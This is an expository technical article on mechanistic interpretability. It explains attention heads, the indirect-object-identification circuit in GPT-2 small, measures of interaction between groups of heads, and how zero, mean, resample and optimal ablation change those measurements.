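# Finding coalitions of attention heads and tracking them under progressive ablation

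## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that move information between positions in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs, study heads mostly by removing them, usually one at a time, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Removing one head at a time works poorly for two kinds of heads. Some contribute only in combination with others, so their individual scores are a poor measure of what they do together. Others contribute almost nothing until another head is removed, after which the behaviour depends on them. To study either kind, researchers have to remove heads in groups.

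### What a head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

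Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the arithmetic of a single head. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$. The better the match with position $j$, the larger the attention weight $A_{ij}$, and softmax makes the weights for each $i$ add up to one. The head's output at position $i$ is

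$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. When $A_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$. Queries and keys settle which positions the information comes from. The other two matrices settle what information moves and in what form it arrives.

The outputs of all the heads in a layer add up in the residual stream, so removing a head is a well-defined operation in which the experimenter replaces one term of the sum. Earlier heads can still affect later ones, because a later head computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that contains what earlier heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three routes. An earlier head can change a later head's queries or its keys, either of which changes where the later head attends, or it can change the values, which changes what the later head passes on from the positions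 it attends to. Two heads don't have to interact in any of these ways. Each head works in a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily use parts that don't overlap.

The best-known case of one head depending on another is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by two properties, which they test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head favours "sat". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position the identity of the token just before it. The induction head's keys use this information, so a query for "cat" matches the position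 of "sat". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models and none in one-layer models, as expected of a mechanism that needs two heads in sequence.

### Circuits, ablation and the logit difference

The previous-token head and the induction head form a small circuit. A circuit is a set of model components that together produce a particular behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Some researchers, including Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use the word only for the smallest subgraph that still reproduces the model's behaviour on a given task.

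To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it. They replace its output with an uninformative value while the model runs and see what changes. Three replacements are common.

- Zero ablation sets the output to a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some reference set of texts.
- Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input, typically a similar sentence that calls for a different answer.

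Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that small changes in the ablation procedure can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score.

For tasks with one right answer and one obvious wrong answer, the effect of an ablation is usually measured by the change in logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for the wrong one. A logit difference of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and a negative value means the wrong one is more probable. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 on a prompt makes the right answer about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

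### The indirect object identification task

That figure, 3.56, is the average logit difference that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small is a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. An IOI prompt names two people and then repeats one of them:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

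The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 of these sentences. One simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the model's computation backwards from the output and found 26 heads that together do roughly this, which they sorted into seven roles. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

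| Role | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and writes down its position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", just after the first "John" | Records that "John" came immediately before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attends to "went", and so also signals that "John" is a repeat and where it first stood |
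| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | Attends to the second "John" and alters the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | Contributes little in the intact model; takes over the copying once the name movers are gone |

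Duplicate-token heads provide the information that "John" has occurred before and where. Previous-token heads, working through induction heads, provide another version of the same information. The S-inhibition heads carry it to the last position, where it suppresses the name movers' attention to "John", so they attend to "Mary".

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how strongly the model's answer depends on the middle link, the S-inhibition heads. They replaced the outputs of these four heads with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, and left every other head to run as usual. The average logit difference went from 3.55 in favor of "Mary" to 3.16 in favor of "John", as the intact name movers now copied the wrong name.

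The negative name movers lower the logit of the correct answer on IOI. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain one of them, head 10.7, by its role in ordinary text. When earlier layers already favour a token that has appeared in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which helps the model predict "war". McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9% of the head's effect on web text to this mechanism. It is usually useful, but on IOI the token that earlier heads favour is the correct one.

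The table groups together some heads that behave differently. Wang and colleagues describe 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 as "fuzzy" members of their groups because their attention is spread over several tokens. Of the eight backup name movers, only four resemble the ordinary ones. Two attend equally to both names, 11.2 attends more to "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The label "backup" covers the heads that began to matter when Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, which reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

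IOI has since become the standard test case for circuit-finding methods, and Miller and colleagues call its circuit the most studied in any language model. The task is convenient because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score, and the templates give control over everything else. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI for these reasons. (It reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, well below 99.3%, presumably because it counts a prompt as correct only when the right name beats every other token, not just the other name.) More importantly, researchers can check a new method's results against a published list of heads. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) takes the links that Wang and colleagues claimed, such as the one from S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, and checks whether a new attribution method ranks the same heads highly.

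The list is known to be incomplete as an answer key. The 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference when every head outside the circuit is ablated, which is good. But a circuit should also respond to damage as the full model does, and Wang and colleagues found cases where this one does not. Their greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, close to the original 3.56. These sets combined heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

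The IOI circuit was found in GPT-2 small, which was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models in 2022. Tigges and colleagues looked for the circuit in Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The overall algorithm was similar across sizes and stayed the same over training, although the particular heads that carried it out could change. One difference is that copy-suppressing heads help with IOI in Pythia, because they lower the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small they hurt. Findings about which roles depend on each other may well carry over to other models, but findings about particular heads, such as 9.9 and 10.7, apply only to GPT-2 small.

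### The value of a set of heads

Let N be the set of heads under study and S any subset of it. The value function v(S) is the model's performance, measured here by average logit difference, when the heads in N that are not in S are ablated and the rest of the model runs normally. So v(N) is the performance of the intact model, and v(∅) is its performance with every head in N ablated. Wang and colleagues score their circuits in nearly the same way, except that they ablate every head outside the circuit.

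Measuring v in full is difficult because it has a value for every subset of heads, and n heads have 2ⁿ subsets. In the preprint *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the IOI circuit, using the model's loss instead of the logit difference. The full 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

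Ranking heads one at a time uses only n + 1 of these values: the score of the intact model, and the score with each head removed in turn. It leaves out the values that show how heads depend on each other. If a model scores 3 intact and still scores 3 after losing either head a or head b, both heads get an importance score of zero. They are irrelevant if the model also scores 3 with both removed, but if it then scores 0, they are substitutes, and either one is enough for the behaviour. If removing either head instead lowers the score from 3 to 0, both rank at the top. Each is useless without the other if removing both also gives 0, whereas their effects simply add up if removing both gives −3. The single-head scores can't distinguish the two cases in each pair, which differ only in v(∅), the score with both heads removed. The formula for the interaction between two heads combines all four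 values. Using more prompts or measuring each head more precisely won't help, because finding v(∅) requires removing both heads at once.

Both kinds of mistake occur on IOI. The S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, and they get low scores from methods in the style of *Edge attribution patching*, which use gradients to estimate what each connection contributes. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a circuit built from only the top-scoring connections loses some of these heads, although the task depends on them.

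The backup name movers show the opposite pattern: they look idle until other heads fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, also a preprint, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, which changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57 on their prompts. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can receive identical scores under any method that relies only on a head's activation, its gradient and its single-ablation effect in the intact model. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that a head's importance depends on which other heads are present.

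Studying coalitions of attention heads under progressive ablation involves three tasks. The first is to find coalitions, sets of heads whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, without measuring all 2ⁿ subsets. The second is to track them under progressive ablation, which means removing heads in stages and remeasuring the rest after each stage, because every removal can change what the others contribute. The third is to judge whether a coalition is stable, with the same members and the same kind of dependence across other prompts, ablation methods and removals, or whether it came from one particular way of measuring. No published study appears to carry out all three on attention heads. Separate studies cover interaction measures, circuit discovery, self-repair and coalitions of neurons, but much of that work consists of 2026 preprints that no one has yet replicated.

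## Measuring whether heads contribute more than their parts

Two heads interact when the contribution of one depends on whether the other is present. To measure this for heads i and j, an experimenter chooses a context C, meaning the set of other heads that stay in place, and evaluates v four times: with both heads, with each head alone and with neither. If C+i stands for the context together with head i, the interaction is

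$$I_C(i,j) = v(C+i+j) - v(C+i) - v(C+j) + v(C)$$

The interaction equals [v(C+i+j) − v(C+j)] − [v(C+i) − v(C)], which is what head i contributes when j is present minus what it contributes when j is absent. If the interaction is zero, the pair contributes the sum of what each head contributes without the other. If it is positive, each head contributes more when the other is present, and the two are complementary. If it is negative, each contributes less when the other is present, and the two are substitutes.

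The model scores 3 with either or both of the substitute heads described earlier and 0 with neither, so their interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3.

Testing one pair of heads takes four evaluations. Testing every pair among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with the rest of the model intact, takes one evaluation of the full model, 144 with a single head removed and 10,296 with a pair removed, which is feasible for a small model. Testing every triple would add another 487,344 evaluations, which is much less practical.

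The interaction is often a small difference between four large, noisy scores. Using the same prompts and replacement activations for all four cancels much of the noise. Aghilar and colleagues prove that this sharing lowers the variance when scores of subsets that differ by one head vary together strongly enough, compared with scores of subsets that differ in both heads. The condition held for every pair of IOI heads they checked, but it failed on an artificial function, the three-input XOR discussed below, where sharing the replacements made the estimates slightly noisier.

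### What "more than the sum" means

Suppose a behaviour adds one point to the logit difference. In one model it needs both heads, and in another either head is enough.

| | Needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| v with both, i only, j only, neither | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Damage from removing i, j, both | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
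| Gain from restoring i, j, both | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

When the behaviour needs both heads (complements), removing one destroys it, so removing the other does no further damage. The joint damage is 1, less than the sum of the separate damages, 2. When either head is enough (substitutes), removing one does no damage but removing both does, so the joint damage exceeds the sum. The pattern reverses when heads are restored to a model that lacks both. Restoring two complements gains more than the sum of the separate gains, and restoring two substitutes gains less.

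This holds for any numbers. With d for damage to the model that has both heads and g for gain to the model that has neither,

$$I_C(i,j) = d_i + d_j - d_{ij} = g_{ij} - g_i - g_j$$

More damage from removing two heads together than the sum of removing each alone indicates that they are substitutes, while more gain from restoring both than the sum of restoring each alone indicates that they are complements. Papers use the word "synergy" for both. If each head has an effect of 0 alone and the two have a joint effect of 1, the pair could be either kind, so a reader has to check whether the experiment started from the full model or an ablated one.

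An informal, unreplicated experiment gave Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open chat model, prompts that list four fruits and count off three of them, leaving the model to name the fourth. Changing one of the counted fruits changes the right answer from "Mango" to "Orange". The logit for "Mango" minus the logit for "Orange" was 9.35 on the original prompt and −10.72 on the changed one. The experiment then ran the model on the changed prompt while inserting head outputs recorded on the original (activation patching), and measured how much of the 20.07-point gap this closed.

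Heads 4 and 9 of layer 12 each closed 17.2% of the gap alone, and together they closed 74.8%. Because these are gains, the interaction is 74.8 − 17.2 − 17.2 = +40.4 percentage points, or about 8.1 points of logit difference, so the heads are complementary. If the same percentages had measured damage to an intact model, the interaction would have been −40.4 percentage points and the heads would have been substitutes.

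These two heads sit in the same layer and run in parallel, so neither can read what the other writes. Something in a later layer must combine their outputs. A positive interaction shows that two heads depend on each other for their effect on the answer, but not where in the model the dependence arises.

In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, a preprint on medical language models, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) started with the intact model and ablated attention heads and a selected set of MLP neurons, which they call anchors, first separately and then together. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the logit of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. In AlphaMed-8B, the effect was 5.557 for the heads, 2.071 for the anchors and 5.822 for both together. They define synergy as the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which is 7.628 here, and interpret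 the resulting −1.806 as redundancy.

If these figures are drops in the margin, as the paper's general convention suggests, the sign rule gives the opposite conclusion. The interaction is +1.806, so the heads and anchors are complements. Removing the anchors lowers the margin by 2.071 while the heads are in place, but by only 5.822 − 5.557 = 0.265 once the heads are gone. If the anchors were substitutes for the heads, removing them would lower the margin more once the heads were gone. The damages do overlap, which may explain the word "redundancy", but damages overlap in this way when components depend on each other.

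Neither reading has much evidence yet. Shreyas and colleagues measured each model only once, without estimating the variance, and they don't interpret the smaller effects in the other five models. A shortfall like this one would also appear if the margin had little further to fall, and this distortion depends on the output measure.

Aghilar and colleagues use "synergy" in the opposite sense, to mean a positive interaction. They measure loss, where lower is better, so every sign in their formula is reversed, but the result still follows the sign rule used here.

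Some researchers summarise the comparison as an additivity ratio, the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects. The ratio is 0.76 for the heads and anchors in AlphaMed-8B, 1.9 for the backup name movers in Gong and colleagues' experiment, and 74.8 / 34.4, or about 2.2, for the two Qwen heads. The last two ratios are similar, but 1.9 is calculated from damage and indicates that the heads are substitutes, while 2.2 is calculated from gains and indicates that they are complements.

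The ratio is also undefined for perfect substitutes, because ablating either head alone does no damage and the denominator is therefore zero. A sum near zero can still inflate it. Shreyas and colleagues report the ratio minus one, and their largest value, 0.678, comes from dividing an excess of 0.122 by a sum of 0.180. They warn against comparing it with the −0.237 for AlphaMed-8B, whose denominator is 7.628. The plain difference is safer, and a ratio should be reported with its denominator.

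### The same pair in different contexts

The subscript C in the formula matters more than it may seem to. Imagine three heads, a, b and c, and a behaviour worth one point that survives as long as any two of them remain. While c is present, a and b are substitutes, since the model can lose either one but not both:

$$I_{\{c\}}(a,b) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$$

Once c is gone, the behaviour needs both of the others:

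$$I_{\varnothing}(a,b) = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$$

The first removal turned a and b from substitutes into complements without changing what either one does. Each removal in progressive ablation changes the context for later measurements, so a change of sign between stages may be real.

A pair of heads that matters a great deal for repairing a damaged run may matter little in an ordinary one. In Qwen, the interaction of +40.4 points between heads 4 and 9 was measured with every other component running on the wrong prompt. On the original prompt, setting the outputs of all 16 heads in layer 12 to zero left 92.6% of the logit difference intact.

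### Groups of three or more

For larger groups, the pair formula extends to the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from cooperative game theory that Aghilar and colleagues call the Möbius coefficient. The dividend of a set T is

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

where |T| is the number of heads in T. For two heads, this is the pair interaction with every other head under study ablated. For three heads it is

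$$m(abc) = v(abc) - v(ab) - v(ac) - v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) - v(\varnothing)$$

The dividends of all subsets of T, including T itself and the empty set, add up to v(T). A set's dividend is therefore the part of its value that the dividends of its smaller subsets don't account for.

As an example, let head a supply information that both b and c can turn into the right answer, roughly as an S-inhibition head does for two name movers. The model scores 3 if a and at least one of b and c are present, and 0 otherwise. Then:

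- m(ab) = 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3
- m(ac) = 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3
- m(bc) = 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0
- m(abc) = 3 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −3

The single heads and the empty set have dividends of zero, so the dividends sum to 3 + 3 + 0 − 3 = 3, the score of the intact model. Two of the pairs each have a dividend equal to the full score, so adding them counts it twice, and the triple's dividend of −3 corrects for this.

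The dividend for b and c is zero because it uses only subsets of T, with all the other heads under study ablated. Without a, neither b nor c can contribute anything, so their ability to replace each other has no effect. With a present, they are perfect substitutes, and the same calculation gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. The dividend, which Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed for combinations of attention heads in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, doesn't average over these contexts. An experimenter who starts from the intact model and removes b and c therefore correctly gets −3, while one who starts from the ablated model and restores them correctly gets 0.

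The Shapley interaction index avoids the choice by averaging over every context. Aghilar and colleagues trace it to a 1999 paper by Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens. For n heads it is

$$\text{SII}(i,j) = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\; I_C(i,j)$$

The weights are equivalent to averaging the interaction over all contexts of each size, from zero other heads to n − 2, and then taking the plain average of the results. Each context size therefore gets the same total weight, however many contexts of that size there are.

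With three heads, each pair has only two contexts, the third head absent and the third head present. In the last example, the index is (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5 for b and c, and (3 + 0)/2 = +1.5 for a and b. Both signs agree with what the heads do. But averaging can also hide interactions completely. For the behaviour that needs any two of three heads, every pair has an interaction of +1 when the third head is absent and −1 when it is present, so the index is zero for all three pairs.

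The dividend and the Shapley index also differ in how much computation they need. The dividend of one set T takes 2 to the power |T| evaluations, or eight for a triple. The Shapley index of a single pair averages over 2ⁿ⁻² contexts with four subsets each, so it requires evaluating every subset of N. Ten heads give 256 contexts, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 small give 2¹⁴². Beyond a couple of dozen heads, computing the exact average is infeasible, so researchers have to sample.

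### A decomposition for resample ablation, and a cheap test

Under resample ablation, v is an average over many replacement texts. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris worked out in 2023 how to split a model's output into separate and joint contributions in this setting. Let f be the model's output as a function of two components, x₀ and y₀ their values on the prompt of interest, and X and Y the values they take on other texts. Then

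$$f(x_0,y_0) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)} f + \big[\mathbb{E}_Y f(x_0,Y) - \mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f\big] + \big[\mathbb{E}_X f(X,y_0) - \mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f\big] + W$$

The first term is the average output when X and Y come from the same text. The first bracket measures how much x₀ matters for an average Y, with X and Y drawn separately, and the second measures how much y₀ matters for an average X. The remainder, W, is the interaction.

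If f is the product xy, the remainder works out as

$$W = (x_0-\mu_X)(y_0-\mu_Y) - \text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

where μ stands for an average. Statisticians call this expression a Wick product, which gives the decomposition its name. Take two unrelated components that both average 1, and a prompt on which both equal 3. The output of 9 splits into a baseline of 1, separate contributions of 2 and 2, and an interaction of 4. If f were simply x + y, the interaction would be zero.

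When X and Y are independent, W equals the pair interaction with v computed by resample ablation. When they vary together, as the outputs of two similar heads usually do, W also subtracts the amount expected from their usual correlation. In practice, an experimenter who ablates two heads can take both replacements from one text or from two different texts. This choice changes the score with both heads ablated, and therefore the interaction.

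W always averages to zero across texts, so it describes a particular prompt. For the average interaction, MacLeod and colleagues use a generalised covariance:

$$K_f(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)} f - \mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f$$

They observe that Wang and colleagues unintentionally measured something close to this for the name movers and their backups, and found that it was large.

The decomposition extends to triples and larger groups, with the same explosion in computation. MacLeod and colleagues point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. They suggest comparing the change in output from ablating all the heads together with the sum of the changes from ablating each one alone. For n heads, this takes only n + 2 evaluations, including one of the intact model. If the joint change differs from the sum, some of the heads interact, although the test doesn't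 show which. If the two are equal, either there are no interactions or they cancel out.

Opposite interactions within a set can easily cancel out. Suppose that heads a and b are both necessary for one point of the score, and that either c or d is enough for another. The single damages are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2, and removing all four heads also lowers the score by 2. The additivity ratio is exactly 1, even though a and b are complements and c and d are substitutes. Testing each pair separately reveals both interactions, since removing either pair lowers the score by 1, while the single damages add up to 2 for a and b and 0 for c and d. In practice, nobody knows in advance where to split the set, so a match between the joint effect and the sum is weak evidence that heads act independently.

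### Three-input XOR

Measuring every pair of heads is also not enough to show whether a group contributes more than its parts. Aghilar and colleagues prove this with the three-input exclusive or (XOR). Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. The model computes this perfectly. Removing an input means replacing it with a random bit.

If even one input is random, the output is 1 half the time, whatever the other two are. So the average output, which serves as v here, is ½ for every set that lacks at least one of the three inputs. With all three in place, v is the correct output, either 0 or 1. Every single input and every pair then has a dividend of zero, and the triple has

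$$m(abc) = v(abc) - \tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{3}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}$$

When computed to third order or higher, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-SHAP, two relatives of the Shapley interaction index, have separate entries for triples. They assign this whole ±½ to the triple and zero to every pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair ±¼, because the interaction between any two inputs is 0 when the third is random and ±½ when it is present, and the index averages the two cases.

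Either answer can mislead. Someone who sees only the zeros will conclude that no inputs depend on each other. The values of ±¼ suggest three moderately strong pair relationships, but no pair has any effect without the third input.

Even the index's sign is uninformative here, because v is the model's output rather than its performance. The sign is positive when the correct output is 1 and negative when it is 0. Using negative squared error as v would fix this. Then v would be −½ for incomplete sets and 0 for the complete one, and every pair would get +¼ on every input. The index would correctly indicate complements, but it would still indicate pairs where there is only a triple.

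Aghilar and colleagues conclude that interaction scores need a richer output than one signed number. Their theorem supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that one signed number per pair isn't enough, because the dividend of the triple is also a single number and it captures the whole effect. They note that the result is not a universal impossibility and that it covers functions whose dividends are zero for single inputs and pairs and first become nonzero at triples or larger sets. Nobody has shown that attention heads behave like this. The theorem doesn't cover the any-two-of-three behaviour, whose pairs have dividends of 1, but the Shapley interaction index fails on it too. That behaviour also seems more likely to occur in a model with backup heads.

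They also trained small networks on XOR and compared the total size of their own scores with the size of the pair indices. The ratios range from about 320 to 412, but a ratio can be this large simply because its denominator is close to zero. Oddly, the Shapley interaction index, which should be ±¼ on any one input, has a ratio of 411, as large as those of the indices that should be zero. This might be because positive and negative values cancel when averaged over many inputs.

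### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

Aghilar and colleagues propose describing each head by the range of its contributions across contexts. Head i contributes v(C+i) − v(C) in context C. Let π be its contribution when every other head under study is ablated. Three numbers follow:

- The unique part U is its smallest contribution in any context.
- The redundant part R is π − U, the amount of its standalone contribution that disappears in the least favourable context.
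- The synergistic part S is its largest contribution in any context minus π, the amount that the most favourable context adds.

The three parts add up to the largest contribution. U can be negative, which means the head makes the model worse in some context. Here are the values for one head in several simple cases, where v is performance.

| Behaviour | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads add 1 point each | 1 | 0 | 0 |
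| Either of two heads is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both of two heads | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs any two of three heads | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-input XOR | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The split separates the first three cases and identifies XOR as pure synergy, whereas the pair indices gave 0 or ±¼ for it. But it doesn't count a head as replaceable if that head needs a partner, because redundancy includes only what a head can do alone. In the fourth row, any one head can be removed without loss, yet R is zero. Likewise, in the example where a supplies information to b and c, all three heads get U = 0, R = 0 and S = 3, although b and c can replace each other and nothing can replace a.

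A version for pairs does better. It takes the largest positive interaction between two heads in any context as their synergy, and the size of the most negative one as their redundancy. In the same example, b and c get a redundancy of 3 and no synergy, while a and b get a synergy of 3 and no redundancy. For the behaviour that needs any two of three heads, each pair correctly gets 1 for both synergy and redundancy, which no single signed number could show. But a maximum doesn't show how common the relevant context is, so two heads that are substitutes in one context out of 256 can get the same redundancy score as two that are substitutes in all of them.

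Aghilar and colleagues state several limits. All the results depend on what replaces a removed component, and they treat that choice as part of the definition of what the method measures. Even if every score is within ε of its true value, U can still be off by 2ε, and R and S by 4ε. When there are too many heads to measure every context, the search may miss the smallest contribution, and the estimate of U is then too high. Since R is π − U, the estimate of redundancy is too low by the same amount, which makes heads look harder to replace than they are.

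Finding backup heads depends on estimating redundancy, and their own test suggests that this estimate is the least reliable, even without attention heads. They trained networks on artificial data with eight features whose roles they knew in advance, and compared the estimates with those roles. The correlation was 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for synergy between pairs. For redundancy it was only 0.19 for single features, varying widely between training runs, and 0.26 for pairs.

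## Choosing the ablation, the output measure and the controls

The value function v(S) depends on the heads in S, what replaces the heads outside S, and the scale used to score the model's answer. The choice of replacement or scale can flip the sign of an interaction or produce one between heads that act independently. The experimenter also has to decide which other sets of heads to compare the result with.

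### What each replacement removes

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads that become active when models are trained to reason, split a head's output on a text x into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of texts, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on text x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with the deviation on another text.

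A head's average output is the same for every prompt, but removing it can still hurt the model's performance, because the later layers were trained with it present. Suppose two heads each add a constant 1 to some quantity, and the later layers work normally as long as the total is at least 1. Zeroing either head leaves the model's score at 3, and zeroing both lowers it to 0. The interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, so the heads look like perfect substitutes, although neither responds to the prompt. Mean ablation leaves both heads' outputs unchanged, so all four scores are 3 and the interaction is zero.

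Resampling has a different weakness, because it adds information as well as removing it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects spoofing and deletion. Deletion is the loss of the information the head's output carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the further harm when the replacement leads later layers to treat the prompt as a different one, or gives them a mix of signals that never occurred in training. The S-inhibition experiment by Wang and colleagues is a clear case of spoofing, since outputs from role-swapped sentences made the model favour the wrong name. Deletion alone should have left the two names about equally likely.

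Spoofing can hide a coalition. For example, a later component might raise a name only if heads a and b both point to it. The score is 3 with both heads intact and 0 with only one replaced, because the two then disagree. If both replacements come from the same role-swapped sentence, the heads agree on the wrong name and the score is −3. The interaction is then 3 − 0 − 0 − 3 = 0, even though each head is useless without the other. If the replacements pointed to no name, the score with both replaced would be 0 and the interaction would be +3.

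To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the head's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

M(x) is the intact model's prediction on prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the head's output set to a, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the head's mean output, to find a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss. A random replacement drawn independently of the prompt can't have a lower expected loss than a*, because its expected loss is an average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Li and Janson therefore attribute to spoofing all the extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation compared with a*.

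On IOI in GPT-2 small, that extra damage was most of the total. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different random names and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

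These results are about single components, and optimal ablation is awkward to use on coalitions. The best constant for one head depends on which other heads are missing, so every subset needs its own optimisation. Fitting new constants for each subset also biases the measured interaction, dᵢ + dⱼ − dᵢⱼ, upwards and makes heads look more complementary, because two constants fitted together do no more joint damage (dᵢⱼ) than the same heads' separately fitted constants used together. Fitting one constant per head and keeping it for every subset would avoid both problems, but the constants would no longer be optimal for larger sets, and Li and Janson do not test this variant on interactions.

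They also acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is less convincing because the model has eight backup name movers on IOI, their own test case.

### Cases where the methods disagree

In an informal, unreplicated test on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, two ablation methods had opposite effects when applied to the same attention head. The test used 2,000 sequences in which a pair of tokens appears and the first of the two later recurs. It measured the activation of one feature that responded to repeats, a direction in the residual stream found by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to break activations into a few active parts). Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 lowered the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing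 the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. For another feature and another head in the same layer, both methods lowered the activation by about 30%.

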